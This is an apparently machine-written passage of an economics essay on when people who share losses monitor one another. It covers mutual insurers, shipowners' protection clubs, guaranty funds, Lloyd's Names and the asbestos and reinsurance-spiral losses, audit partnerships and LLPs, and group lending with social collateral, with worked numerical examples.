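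The ten peers could instead pay a guard 0.8, or 0.08 each. Each would prefer the other nine to pay, so the group would have to make the fee compulsory, perhaps by collecting it with the loan instalments. The guard does not share the loss, so someone must check that he does the work, as with an inspector hired by the lender.

Rewards for detecting carelessness give the monitor a stake in finding it. If A is certain to be careless and a visit corrects this half the time, a reward of 1 for each success offsets the 0.5 that B would lose by going without it. If A is careless only half the time, a visit saves B less on average and earns the reward less often, so the reward must rise to 2.6. A group that had largely stopped carelessness would need to offer still more to keep its members monitoring. A large reward also tempts B to accuse a careful member, unless the others can check the accusation.

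Monitoring is easier to sustain when members can do it during their ordinary work. Suppose farmers take turns to draw water from a canal. The next farmer in line waits at the gate because he wants his water on time, and he can see whether the one before him takes too long. The farmer finishing his turn can see whether the next one opens the gate early. Neither makes a special trip, so even a small personal loss is reason enough to watch. A farmer at the far end of the canal may also lose water, but he would have to leave his own fields to find out who took it.

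## Insurers owned by their policyholders

The policyholders of a mutual fire insurer own the company together and bear one another's losses, but they usually can't see one another at work as farmers who share a canal can. A mutual has no shareholders. After a good year it can pay its policyholders a dividend or lower their premiums, and after a bad one it can raise premiums or, if the policies allow it, levy an assessment. NAMIC's *What It Means*, an overview from the trade association of American mutual insurers, puts mutuals' share of the US property and casualty market at just under half.

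Mutual ownership might reduce risk by ending a conflict between an insurer's owners and its customers, because they are the same people. It might also lead policyholders to monitor one another, since each helps pay for the others' losses. Economists have credited mutuals with both advantages, but an insurer can benefit from mutual ownership even if its policyholders don't monitor one another.

### What common ownership changes

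Suppose an insurer holds 110 and will owe 100 in claims. It can keep the money in safe bonds or make an investment that is equally likely to leave it with 130 or 80. The investment is worse on average, leaving 105 rather than 110. But shareholders keep whatever remains after claims, so they get 10 from the bonds and an average of 15 from the investment. Policyholders bear the cost, receiving on average only 90 of the 100 they are owed.

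In a mutual, the same people receive the claim payments and the surplus. Together they get 110 if the insurer buys bonds and 105 on average if it gambles, so they have no reason to want the gamble. This holds even if no policyholder knows how careful the others are.

In a mutual insurer, managers choose the investments, and policyholders have little control over the managers. A company with shareholders can pay its managers in shares, and a large investor can press for changes or buy the company and replace them. A mutual has none of these tools. If its managers waste 100,000 a year and it has 10,000 policyholders, each loses 10 a year, which is too little to justify spending a day at the annual meeting.

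Mayers and Smith (1988), in *Ownership Structure across Lines of Property-Casualty Insurance*, studied how ownership varies with the kind of insurance a company sells. They had argued in 1981 that if managers are harder to control in a mutual, mutuals should be more common where managers have little discretion. On this view, a mutual might do well in ordinary house insurance, where it can price thousands of similar policies from a table, and less well with unusual risks that require judgment. The pattern cannot be absolute, because NAMIC reports that mutuals write at least a tenth of the business in every line of insurance it covers. If policyholders do little to monitor the managers they employ, they probably do little to monitor each other.

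### Policies that share the insurer's results

In *A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard*, Smith and Stutzer (1995) model mutuals as an efficient response to moral hazard combined with aggregate uncertainty, meaning risks that affect many policyholders at once, such as a dry summer. They argue that what insurers cannot observe about their customers explains mutuals' contracts better than conflicts among owners, managers and customers do.

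Mutuals often sell participating policies, under which what a policyholder pays or receives depends partly on how the whole group fares. In earlier work, Smith and Stutzer analysed how such policies could sort customers by risk. For a simplified example, suppose a mutual charges 8 less than its rivals but pays 100 less than the full amount on each claim from a year of heavy losses. A customer with a 5 per cent chance of claiming in such a year gives up 5 on average to save 8, so she takes the policy. A customer with a 15 per cent chance would give up 15 on average, so she buys from a rival that pays in full.

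The same terms can reward customers for taking precautions. If a precaution costing 7 would reduce a customer's chance of claiming in a bad year from 15 to 5 per cent, it saves her 10 on average under the participating policy and nothing under a policy that always pays in full. Her own contract therefore gives her a reason to take the precaution, even if nobody monitors her. An equal assessment on all members of a large mutual would not have this effect, because her own fire would barely change the amount she paid.

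### Thousands of policyholders or a few hundred shipowners

Suppose faulty wiring in one house adds one percentage point to the chance of a fire costing $200,000. Repairing it would save the mutual that insures the house $2,000 on average. If 10,000 policyholders share the mutual's costs equally, each would save 20 cents, so none of them will visit the house even if a visit is certain to get the wiring repaired. But the mutual can send an inspector for $50, or half a cent per policyholder.

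A mutual can overcome free-riding by including the cost of inspection in the premium. The factory mutuals, which were fire insurers owned by American mill owners, did this. Such inspection is delegated monitoring, in which one appointed party does the work for everyone. An insurer owned by shareholders can hire inspectors too.

Peer monitoring is more plausible in protection and indemnity clubs, the mutuals that insure shipowners against claims by other people, such as injured crew or the owners of damaged cargo. Shipowners founded the first club in 1855, according to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026), which proposes similar pools for AI systems. A British law passed the previous year had exposed them to liabilities that ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover. Twelve clubs now insure more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

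Shipowners sit on each club's board, and professional managers run the club from day to day. The clubs inspect ships and can charge an owner more or refuse cover if he neglects safety or crew training. If a club's income falls short of its claims, it can levy an extra call, which is the shipowners' name for an assessment.

Even in a club of this kind, most inspections would not be worth the expense to an individual member. Suppose a club has 200 equal members, and poor maintenance of one ship adds one percentage point to the chance of a $10 million claim. If a $5,000 survey corrects the problem half the time, it saves the club $50,000 on average, or $250 per member. No member would pay for the survey alone, but all of them would gain if the club spent $25 of each member's money on it. A $250 saving might still prompt a shipowner to telephone the club about a rusting ship he had already seen,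 while a householder would hardly make a similar call to save 20 cents.

### How a claim spreads between clubs

A club bears a claim by one of its members up to a limit, currently $10 million, and shares the excess with the other clubs. Suppose the twelve clubs contribute equally, each has 200 equal members, and a shipowner causes a $40 million loss that the clubs cover entirely among themselves. The shipowner's club pays the first $10 million and a twelfth of the remaining $30 million, for a total of $12.5 million. If it recovers all of this from its members through an extra call, each pays $62,500. Each of the other clubs pays $2.5 million, or $12,500 per member.

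| Size of claim | Each member of the shipowner's club pays | Each member of another club pays |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $50,000 | $0 |
| $40 million | $62,500 | $12,500 |

Sharing large claims protects a club from ruin, but it also gives the club less reason to prevent them. In the example, a claim four times as large costs the shipowner's fellow members only a quarter more. The other eleven clubs together pay $27.5 million, so they have good reason to care how strictly his club inspects its ships. Free-riding should be less severe between clubs than among thousands of householders, because there are only eleven of them and each pays a substantial sum, $2.5 million.

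The clubs jointly buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against still larger claims. Afroze reports that in 2025–26 it covered a single claim up to $3.1 billion, and that the clubs had agreed to share any excess, with a backstop of about $9 billion. Members pay for a loss in the reinsured range mainly through later increases in the price of reinsurance.

Afroze argues that members have an incentive to focus on safety because they all pay for a big loss. But a shipowner in a club of 200 bears only a small part of his own claim, so the club has to restore his incentive to be careful through higher charges, inspections or the threat of refusing cover. That threat can be serious because many jurisdictions require shipowners to carry this insurance, though another club may accept him.

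Afroze also credits the clubs with substantial improvements in safety, through standards for inspection, crew training and responses to pollution, but gives no accident figures. The claim is hard to test because few large ships sail without club insurance, which leaves little to compare insured ships with. If clubs refuse the most dangerous ships, the ones they insure will have fewer accidents even if no owner changes his behaviour. Better navigation and government inspection may also have made ships safer over the same period.

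### Paying for a competitor's failure

Unlike a shipowners' club, which can turn applicants away, American insurers cannot choose the competitors whose failures they must help pay for. According to the Cato Institute's *Should Feds Regulate Insurance Company Solvency*, the national association of state insurance regulators adopted a model law for guaranty funds in 1969, after a Senate bill had proposed a federal fund. When an insurer fails, its state's fund pays part of the claims. Most funds then charge the surviving insurers a flat percentage of their premiums. In 2001, 32 of these funds levied $739 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Alliance Study Says P/C Guaranty Fund Assessments Hit 15-Year High* (2003).

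A guaranty fund could make insurers more careful or less. Under the monitoring hypothesis, insurers watch their rivals and press regulators to act, because they will have to pay if a rival fails. Under the risk-subsidy hypothesis, insurers take more risk because the fund protects their customers. In the earlier example, the insurer's gamble cost policyholders 10 on average, so well-informed customers would have avoided that insurer or demanded a lower premium. If a guaranty fund makes up any shortfall, they have no reason to do either. The shareholders still gain 5 on average, and rival insurers bear the cost.

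Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997), in *Guaranty funds and risk-taking*, tested these predictions by examining how property and liability insurers changed their investments around the time states passed guaranty-fund laws. The states acted in different years between 1969 and 1981, so a change in the economy in any one year is less likely to explain the changes in insurers' investments. Studies of bank deposit insurance have had difficulty ruling out such explanations.

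The insurers' investments became riskier after the laws passed, but the increase was statistically significant only for insurers owned by shareholders. Lee and colleagues concluded that the funds' structure gave insurers, especially shareholder-owned ones, counterproductive incentives. Surviving insurers may still have done some monitoring, but not enough to outweigh the added temptation to take risks.

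The result for mutuals does not by itself show that they responded differently from shareholder-owned companies, because an increase that is not statistically significant may still be real. Even if they did respond differently, that would not show that policyholders had monitored anyone. With a guaranty fund, a mutual's policyholders would also gain from the gamble in the example, receiving 115 on average instead of 110. But the mutual's managers own no shares that would rise in value if the gamble succeeded, so they may see little reason to take the risk.

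A later episode fits this explanation. In the 1980s, life insurers sold pension plans contracts with guaranteed returns and backed them with shares and junk bonds, many of which lost value. Wells, Epermanis and colleagues found that managers of shareholder-owned insurers were more likely than managers of mutuals to shift into these riskier assets.

### Further evidence on guaranty funds

Later research mostly supports the risk-subsidy hypothesis. *The Risk-Shifting Behavior of Insurers under Different Guarantee Schemes* (Dong, Gründl and Schlütter, 2013) reviews a 1999 study by Downs and Sommer, which also found that guaranty funds led shareholder-owned insurers to take more risk. Insurers with less capital were more likely to do so because they had less of their own money to lose.

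Lee and Smith, in *Property-Casualty Insurance Guaranty Funds and Insurer Vulnerability to Misfortune*, found that after a state set up a guaranty fund, the ratio of losses to premiums fell significantly in commercial multi-peril insurance, which covers businesses against several kinds of loss. The fall was larger than insurers would have caused by raising premiums to cover their assessments. Lee and Smith suspected that insurers were understating the claims they would have to pay in future, which lets an insurer set aside less money and look healthier than it is.

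An insurer in trouble can also sell more policies, often at low prices, and use the new premiums to pay old claims. Bohn and Hall (1997), in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, found that more than a third of failed property and casualty insurers had increased their premium income by over 50 per cent in the two years before failure. The growth was greater in kinds of insurance where claims arrive long after the premium. Competitors could presumably see some of this growth, so ignorance alone may not explain why they failed to stop it.

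The surviving insurers had little reason to act, however. If 40 equal companies share an expected shortfall of 10, preventing it saves each of them only 0.25. Many would save even less, because the Cato Institute explains that most states let insurers recover assessments through later premiums and others let them deduct assessments from their taxes. An insurer that recovers four-fifths of what it pays would save 0.05. Insurers also have no general right to inspect a rival's books or stop it from selling cheap policies, and can do little more than complain to the regulator. Commenting on the industry study in Insurance Journal's report, Kenney described assessments as overhead that a company "has absolutely no control over." Insurers have an interest in complaining about such charges, but the remark fits their position, since they must pay for rivals they cannot correct.

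Regulators appear to have had more influence. Bohn and Hall found less of this abuse of guaranty funds where regulators had more resources.

In *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem*, Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan compared life insurers in states where taxpayers helped pay for failures with those in states where they did not. Where taxpayers did not pay, insurers' portfolios had lower overall stock-market risk. These insurers held more risky assets but also more capital to absorb losses. This is some evidence for the monitoring hypothesis, since one would expect companies that could not pass the cost on to taxpayers to work harder to prevent failures. But the comparison does not show who did the monitoring, and the states may have differed in other ways that affected insurers' investments.

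Charging surviving insurers more when another fails would strengthen their incentive to monitor each other, but could also endanger them. In Bernier and Mahfoudhi's model (*On the Economics of Postassessments in Insurance Guaranty Funds*, 2010), charging the other members after a failure makes them more likely to default. For example, an insurer with a surplus of 3 can survive one assessment of 2, but a second would bankrupt it and leave the others to pay its claims.

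### Charging insurers for the risks they take

A flat charge does not rise when an insurer takes more risk, and an insurer that has failed does not pay an assessment. *Risk-Based Premiums for Insurance Guaranty Funds* sets out formulas for charging each insurer according to its risk. In principle, this would give insurers a direct reason to be careful that does not depend on monitoring by their competitors.

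However, the charge may have to be higher than the expected cost to the fund. Dong and colleagues modelled an insurer that collects premiums and then decides how much of its money to put into risky investments. When the guaranty fund charged a flat rate of either 1 or 10 per cent of premiums, shareholders did best if the insurer put everything into risky investments. A charge that only covered the fund's expected payments did not reliably prevent this. It stopped the insurer from gaining at the fund's expense, but shareholders could still gain at the expense of policyholders, who had already paid their premiums. The insurer chose safer investments only when the fund added a substantial surcharge to the expected cost.

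## When members cannot see each other's risks: Lloyd's Names and large partnerships

American insurers can usually recover much of what they pay when a rival fails, but the individual members of Lloyd's of London could lose everything they owned. Most partners in large accounting and law firms also had unlimited liability until the 1990s. If a large personal stake were enough to make people monitor those whose mistakes they pay for, both groups should have been unusually watchful.

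### Names, syndicates and agents

Lloyd's is an insurance market rather than a company. Its traditional members, called Names, were mostly wealthy individuals who backed insurance policies with their own money. A Name joined one or more syndicates, groups of members for whom a professional underwriter accepted risks. A managing agent ran each syndicate and employed its underwriter, while a members' agent advised the Name on which syndicates to join. The England and Wales Court of Appeal, ruling on a fraud claim by former Names in *Jaffray & Ors v Society of Lloyd's* (2002), quoted a 1981 brochure in which Lloyd's told applicants that the agent was "in complete control of the underwriting affairs of his Names."

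HMRC's *Introduction to Lloyd's*, a guide by the British tax authority, explains that Names had unlimited personal liability for their share of a syndicate's losses. Liability was several, so if a syndicate lost £10 million, a Name with a 1 per cent share owed £100,000, whether or not the other members could pay. Although a central fund and later levies spread some of the losses that members left unpaid, a Name had little reason to check on other Names and needed to watch the underwriter instead.

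Suppose poor underwriting adds ten percentage points to the chance that this Name will have to pay £100,000. If questioning the underwriter would correct the problem half the time, the questions are worth £5,000 to the Name, easily enough to justify a day in London. But a retired farmer who cannot tell good underwriting from bad might succeed one time in a thousand, which makes his questions worth £10. Raising the possible bill to £1 million makes them worth only £100, so even a very large loss adds little incentive to monitor when monitoring almost never works.

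Many people became Names despite the prospect of ruin. Their number rose from fewer than 2,000 at the end of the Second World War to 6,001 in 1970, 18,552 in 1980 and a peak of 32,433 in 1988, according to *Ultimate Risk* (2011), a blog review of Adam Raphael's book about Lloyd's.

### Old policies and new members

A syndicate kept a separate account for each year's policies. It normally closed the account after three years through "reinsurance to close", paying a premium to the members of the next year's account, who took over all the claims still to come. The underwriter who set the premium acted for both the members who paid it and those who received it. Most Names belonged to both years, so an error mainly moved money between their own accounts. But a newcomer took on a share of the old claims without having received any of the old profits.

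Suppose an account has £20 million of claims still to come, but the underwriter estimates them at £12 million and transfers that amount to the next year's members, who inherit a shortfall of £8 million. A newcomer with a 1 per cent share has in effect lost £80,000 on policies that other people sold. To discover this before joining, he would have had to estimate the claims himself, and some of the policies might be 25 years old.

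Such estimates proved badly wrong for asbestos. Workers who had breathed asbestos dust in the 1940s and 1950s fell ill decades later and sued the producers, who claimed on liability policies that Lloyd's syndicates had sold long before. According to the Court of Appeal, fewer than 1,000 claims had been filed in American federal courts by 1980, about 100,000 by the end of 1988 and 450,000 by 2000. Underwriters also disagreed about whether the policies that had to pay were those in force when a worker breathed the dust or those in force when he became ill.

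In February 1982 a group of auditors wrote to Lloyd's about the "impossibility of determining the liability in respect of asbestosis" and asked for instructions. Lloyd's sent letters to agents and auditors, and syndicates went on closing accounts. An underwriter who could not estimate the remaining claims had to leave the account open, and in 1985 at least 20 syndicates exposed to asbestos and similar claims left their 1982 accounts open. This protected the next year's members but trapped the existing ones. A Name could not fully leave Lloyd's while one of his accounts was open, so the warning an open account gave him came too late for him to leave.

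People outside Lloyd's could still have chosen not to join, but in June 1985 its chairman, Peter Miller, told members that applications were running 20 per cent above the previous year's and that about 9,000 existing members wanted to take on more business. He thought it was a good time to join.

### Claims that went round in circles

A second set of losses came from a run of disasters between 1987 and 1990, including storms in northern Europe, the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform and Hurricane Hugo. Syndicates had protected themselves with excess-of-loss reinsurance, which pays the part of an insurer's loss above an agreed amount, and many had bought it from one another.

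Bain's *Insurance Spirals and the Lloyd's Market* reproduces an example with two insurers, A and B. Each keeps the first $1 million of any loss and buys $9 million of cover above that from the other. A then has to pay a policyholder $3 million.

| Payment | A's total payments | B's total payments |
|---|---|---|
| A pays the policyholder $3 million | $3 million | $0 |
| B pays A $2 million | $3 million | $2 million |
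| A pays B $1 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| B pays A $1 million | $4 million | $3 million |
| The last two payments repeat until A has no cover left | $11 million | $9 million |

A recovers $9 million of the $11 million it pays, and B recovers $8 million of its $9 million, so A loses $2 million and B loses $1 million. Together they pay out $20 million for an original loss of $3 million. If B had bought only $4 million of cover, B would have run out first and lost the $2 million instead. The extra loss falls on whichever insurer runs out of reinsurance first, even if the other sold the original policy. A Name on B's syndicate would therefore have needed to read A's contracts as well as B's. In the real market, dozens of insurers reinsured one another.

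Reinsurers normally charge less for cover that starts at a very high level of loss, because few disasters are big enough to reach it. In a spiral, even a fairly small disaster can reach it, because the same claim keeps returning to the same reinsurers. Bain argues that premiums in the London market did not reflect this. He cites an estimate that Piper Alpha led to claims of about ten times the insured loss. Lloyd's bore 55 per cent of that loss and 36 per cent of the loss from Hurricane Hugo, although an independent estimate had put its likely share of a major American storm in 1984 at about 15 per cent. Bain also quotes a 1994 finding that even the underwriters who sold this reinsurance "did not fully understand the effect of the spiral."

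The spiral also delayed news of losses. In October 1988 Stephen Merrett, a leading underwriter, told the Committee of Lloyd's that each turn of the payment cycle took at least two or three months, so those who would finally pay did not yet know it. According to the minutes, he said some syndicates had gone well beyond their reinsurance cover three years in a row, "and yet their Names knew nothing about it."

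FindLaw's *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal* puts the market's losses from 1988 to 1992 at about £8 billion. Bain cites an estimate that certain syndicates lost £3.5 billion on excess-of-loss reinsurance between 1989 and 1992. Lloyd's kept accounts open for three years, so it did not announce its 1988 loss of half a billion pounds until 1991. It announced losses of £2 billion and nearly £3 billion in the next two years. Split equally among 32,000 Names, £8 billion would be £250,000 each, but some syndicates lost far more than others. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the losses had wiped out the personal assets of hundreds of members.

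### Monitors who relied on one another

Names could reasonably expect someone else to do the monitoring. The agency appointed an auditor, approved by Lloyd's, to check each underwriter's estimates, and a committee at Lloyd's reviewed the auditors' reports. But the committee relied on the auditors, and the auditors relied on the underwriters, who knew most about the policies. The trial judge in the fraud case found that those running Lloyd's were generally entitled to assume that the auditors were doing their job competently.

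Lloyd's had signs that the estimates were too low. In three successive years, auditors reported 57, 40 and 48 cases in which the premium for closing an account had proved inadequate. Lloyd's asked for explanations of the larger shortfalls but left the estimates to the agents. Miller told members that a regulator should make sure the right controls were in place, and that Lloyd's did not set out to monitor the market's daily activities. Lloyd's had delegated monitoring, but nobody at the top of the chain made an independent estimate of the asbestos losses.

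A task force set up in 1990 tried to estimate Lloyd's total bill for asbestos and pollution, with help from the consultants McKinsey, but concluded that the uncertainties were too great. Producing a reliable figure later took three years and more than £100 million. That was far too much for one Name to spend alone, though it came to only about £3,000 per Name, a small sum compared with the losses. Even £100 million might not have produced a good estimate in 1982, when most of the lawsuits had yet to begin.

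### What insiders knew

Between 1974 and 1982 some syndicates transferred their old claims to others through run-off policies. Three well-known underwriters, Outhwaite, Merrett and Meacock, sold these policies and so took on much of the asbestos risk. In 1982 Murray Lawrence's syndicate bought cover from Outhwaite's and Meacock's syndicates, which agreed to pay its old claims above $55 million, without upper limit. Lawrence, as deputy chairman of Lloyd's, also wrote its letter to agents after the auditors' warning. Don Tayler, a member of the market's working party on asbestos, also reinsured his syndicate's old years in early 1982.

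Some Names suspected that insiders had used what they knew to protect their own syndicates. A panel that Lloyd's appointed in 1989 found no prima facie case of misconduct, and in 1995 the law firm Freshfields reached the same conclusion. Neither was fully independent, because the chief executive of Lloyd's chaired the panel and Freshfields acted for Lloyd's in the fraud case. But a senior barrister reviewed Freshfields' conclusions and agreed with them.

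The underwriters who sold the run-off policies were insiders too, but their expertise and position did not stop them from misjudging the risk badly. In a 1988 report, Freshfields criticised Outhwaite for not investigating the asbestos problem more thoroughly. Merrett had chaired the Lloyd's committee responsible for members' solvency, yet Names on his syndicate successfully sued his agency for negligence.

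The Walker Report of June 1992 examined allegations that Lloyd's discriminated against outside Names, but clearing individuals of misconduct would not show whether insiders earned more than outside Names on average. A member who worked in the market could have chosen better syndicates through casual conversation with colleagues.

### What the courts decided

The Independent reported that some 17,000 Names had joined 30 legal actions. Many sued their agents for negligence, and some won or settled. Suing Lloyd's itself was harder, because the courts had held that it owed Names no duty of care. The Names in *Jaffray* therefore had to prove fraud. They argued that Lloyd's had told prospective members its audits were rigorous while knowing that it could not estimate its asbestos losses.

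The Names lost at trial in 2000. Insurance Times reported that the judge found the committee members had acted honestly but described a "staggering" catalogue of failings. He also found that Lloyd's had made none of the statements the Names complained of. He rejected their allegation that Lloyd's recruited new members to dilute the coming losses, and they did not pursue the wider conspiracy allegation on appeal. In 2002 the Court of Appeal held that Lloyd's had stated in the brochures that it had an auditing system which produced reasonable estimates of future claims, and that this was untrue throughout the disputed period, 1978 to 1988. But the appeal failed because the Names had not proved that Lloyd's knew the statement was untrue or was reckless about whether it was true.

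Given the court's conclusion, the people running the market may have honestly believed in a system that did not work. Outsiders were even less likely to notice that it was failing. The trial judge thought that Sir William Jaffray, who joined in 1982, had probably relied on conversations with his agents and possibly with a cousin.

### The end of unlimited liability at Lloyd's

The market settled most of the litigation in 1996. Lloyd's offered Names £3.2 billion, about £1.1 billion of it from agents, their insurers and auditors, in return for giving up their legal claims. Almost 95 per cent accepted. A new company, Equitas, took over nearly all the market's liabilities from 1992 and earlier, and Names paid it a premium, which the settlement reduced. Even those who refused the offer had to pay the premium. Names still depended on Equitas staying solvent. In 2006 Equitas agreed to pass its liabilities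 to a company in Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway group, which would provide up to $7 billion of further cover.

Lloyd's had admitted companies with limited liability at the start of 1994. HMRC explains that the settlement was partly meant to attract such members by assuring them they would not share old losses. These investors did not have to learn to judge asbestos claims, because Lloyd's had removed those claims from what they were buying.

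### Partners who answered for one another

Partners in a professional firm know far more about one another's work than Names knew about underwriting, and traditionally they had more liability for one another. In a general partnership they are usually jointly and severally liable for malpractice, so a partner could lose his house over a claim by a client he has never met. According to HKICPA, the Hong Kong accountants' institute, a large successful claim is paid first from insurance, then from the firm's own assets, and then from the partners' personal assets.

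Economists including Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen thought unlimited liability encouraged partners to consult and monitor one another. In Carr and Mathewson's model (*Unlimited Liability as a Barrier to Entry*, 1988), limited liability resolves conflicts within a firm efficiently, while unlimited liability makes capital more expensive and keeps firms too small. The two views are compatible, since partners might monitor one another well in a small firm but refuse to let it grow because they will not accept liability for strangers.

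But many firms did grow. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets from the threat of liability*, point out that a partner in a firm of a hundred has to worry about ninety-nine colleagues, compared with one in a firm of two. PricewaterhouseCoopers carried out nearly 65,000 of the British audits in their ten-year study. A partner who reviewed one audit each working day would need about 26 years to get through a single year's work. Specialisation makes the task even harder. Kandel and Lazear saw an advantage in partners having similar occupations, but a tax adviser may not notice that an audit team failed to check a client's stock.

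Meanwhile, open claims against Britain's six largest accounting firms rose from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993, and the average of the three largest claims rose from about £39 million to £487 million, according to Lennox and Li. Insurers became reluctant to cover auditors because past claims no longer helped them predict future ones. Partners may have watched one another more closely as a result, but they also lobbied governments to limit their liability.

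### What changed in a limited liability partnership

Texas created the limited liability partnership, or LLP, in 1991, and other American states followed. Murphy, writing in the Indiana Law Journal, called it the most radical departure yet from traditional ideas of liability in law partnerships. All the major American audit firms had become LLPs by the end of 1994, and Britain allowed the form in 2001.

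An LLP protects a partner's personal assets from claims over a colleague's negligence but not over his own, and he can still lose the money he has in the firm. Suppose a firm has ten partners, each with personal assets of £2 million. One is negligent, and the client's loss exceeds the firm's insurance and assets by £5 million. The table compares a traditional partnership whose members split the shortfall equally, an LLP, and a company that protects everyone's personal assets.

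| | Traditional partnership | LLP | Limited company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent partner pays | £0.5 million | £2 million | £0 |
| Each other partner pays | £0.5 million | £0 | £0 |
| Client's unpaid loss | £0 | £3 million | £5 million |

If careful work makes such a claim one percentage point less likely, a partner in the traditional partnership saves £5,000 in personal assets whether he or a colleague is careful. In the LLP, his own care saves him £20,000 and a colleague's saves him nothing. The change therefore gives him less reason to monitor others and more reason to be careful himself. Lennox and Li explain that theory alone cannot predict whether audits will get better or worse.

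### Did audits get worse?

In the United States, every major audit firm switched to limited liability at about the same time, which left no similar firms for comparison. Britain was more useful because many firms kept unlimited liability. Lennox and Li studied almost 393,000 audits by 95 British firms from 1999 to 2008. They compared how audits changed over time at the 38 firms that became LLPs and at the firms that did not.

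They found no significant change in how often auditors attached a warning or qualification to a company's accounts, and no more signs that clients had manipulated their reported profits. Fees and market shares stayed about the same, so clients do not seem to have thought they were losing anything valuable. Share prices of listed clients did not react significantly either. However, firms that became LLPs took on a greater proportion of publicly traded clients, which are more likely to lead to lawsuits. The proportion rose by about 0.6 percentage points from a low base, since fewer than 3 per cent of all audits were of such companies.

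Lennox and Li also asked firms about their decisions. All 14 LLPs that replied had wanted to protect their partners' assets. Of the 11 firms that replied and had kept unlimited liability, eight gave the privacy of their accounts as an important reason, because an LLP has to publish them. The replies are few, but they don't suggest that firms kept unlimited liability mainly to make partners monitor one another.

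These results do not prove that partners had never monitored one another. Monitoring may have declined while partners took more care over their own audits, leaving average quality unchanged. A drop in quality may also have been too small for these measures to detect. And partners in an LLP still share the loss if a scandal destroys the firm, so they keep some reason to monitor even when their personal assets are protected.

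Firth and colleagues found a different result in China. In *Auditors' Organizational Form, Legal Liability, and Reporting Conservatism*, they report that between 2000 and 2004 auditors in unlimited partnerships were more likely to issue warnings or qualifications than auditors in limited companies. The Chinese companies protected negligent partners as well as innocent ones, as in the last column of the table, so a partner there had less reason to take care over his own work than a partner in a British LLP. Together, the two studies are consistent with the view that liability for one's own mistakes improves audits more than liability for a colleague's. But Lennox and Li suggest that the results may differ because Britain had stronger institutions to keep auditors careful. More frequent warnings also do not always mean better auditing, since some may be unnecessary.

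A large firm can employ specialists to review its audits, and partners who are liable for one another have a reason to pay for them. This helps only if the partners can tell whether the reviewers are any good. Names similarly relied on agents and auditors to judge risks for them, and unlimited liability did not make Names any better at judging those agents and auditors.

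## Penalties members can impose on one another

Lloyd's Names could not judge the risks they were paying for, whereas village borrowers and city bankers often know a great deal about their peers. That knowledge prevents carelessness only if a careless member has something to fear. Suppose member A gains 3 from being careless, and the other members notice half the time. If they always impose a penalty of 10 when they notice, the average penalty is 5, which is enough to deter A. If they impose it only half the time they notice, the average falls to 2.5 and A stays careless.

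Members may well hold back from penalizing one another, because by the time B learns that A has wasted a loan, the money is gone. Refusing to help with A's harvest will not bring it back, and B loses A's help in return. B may refuse anyway, out of anger or because the others would think less of someone who let the matter pass. Economists call the relationships and standing that a member loses by letting the group down "social collateral". Like a house pledged as security, social collateral deters a borrower only if she values it and expects to lose it.

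### How one default becomes two

Besley and Coate (1995), in *Group Lending, Repayment Incentives and Social Collateral*, analysed when borrowers who are liable for each other's loans will choose to repay. They found that joint liability can raise repayment, because a borrower who has done well may pay for a partner who has not. But it can also lead a borrower who would have repaid her own loan to default on it when the lender demands her partner's as well.

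Suppose two borrowers owe 100 each, and each one's project is equally likely to bring in 100, 300 or 500. The lender can make a defaulter's life unpleasant and seize some of her goods, a penalty equivalent to half her income. With an individual loan, a borrower who has 300 or 500 repays, because the penalty for defaulting would be 150 or 250. A borrower who has 100 defaults and accepts a penalty of 50.

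Under joint liability, the lender penalises both borrowers unless it receives the full 200. A borrower with 500 will repay the whole 200 if her partner pays nothing, because her penalty would be 250. A borrower with 300 faces a penalty of only 150, so she defaults if her partner refuses to pay, and the lender loses the 100 it would have collected from her on an individual loan.

Suppose that a borrower who refuses to pay her share when her partner is willing to pay also loses standing in the village that she values at 60. A borrower with 100 would then lose a total of 110 by refusing, so she pays.

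| The two incomes | Loans repaid: individual liability | Loans repaid: joint liability | Loans repaid: joint liability and social penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 and 300 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 and 500 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both 300 or more | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without the social penalty, the gains and losses from joint liability cancel out, and borrowers repay 67 per cent of loans under either contract. If an income of 300 were twice as likely as one of 500, joint liability would lower repayment to 59 per cent. The social penalty raises repayment to 89 per cent in both cases. The last row assumes that two borrowers with incomes of 300 trust each other to pay, because neither would pay if she expected the other to refuse.

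A social penalty of 40 would not change the decision of a borrower with 100, who would still rather lose 90 than pay 100. According to *Group Lending Under Dynamic Incentives as a Borrower Discipline Device* (2000), Besley and Coate's result is that group lending may reduce moral hazard if members can credibly threaten severe enough social penalties.

Higher repayment does not always make a contract better for borrowers. Arnold, Reeder and Steger, in *On the Viability of Group Lending when Microfinance Meets the Market*, reworked the model for a market in which lenders compete. Lenders may offer individual loans even though group loans have a higher repayment rate and a lower break-even interest rate, because group lending can cause large deadweight losses, or harm that benefits nobody. In the example without social penalties, a borrower with 300 whose partner refuses to pay suffers a penalty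 of 150, although she was willing to repay her own 100.

### Evidence of social pressure

The clearest evidence comes from cases in which chance, or an experimenter, decided how much pressure people could apply.

Some groups formed by FINCA-Peru, a microfinance lender, had closer ties than others, largely by chance. Members who lived nearer to the rest of their group, or were culturally more like them, repaid more reliably and saved more. Relationships deteriorated after a default, which suggests that members penalised defaulters, though close ties might also have helped in other ways, such as by leading neighbours to lend one another money in a bad week.

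Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Referrals*, tested social pressure without making anyone liable for another's loan. A South African lender offered customers a 100-rand bonus for referring a friend. It promised some customers the bonus if it approved the friend's loan, and others only if the friend repaid. After approving the loans, it changed the bonus terms for some customers without warning. The researchers could then compare friends who were referred under the same promise, but by customers who now had different reasons to press them to repay.

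There was no evidence that customers picked more reliable friends when the bonus depended on repayment, but friends were much more likely to repay if their repayment would earn the customer the bonus. A customer who already knows the borrower can apply pressure easily, so a small reward was enough. It is unclear from the default rates whether customers threatened their friends, reminded them or helped them find the money.

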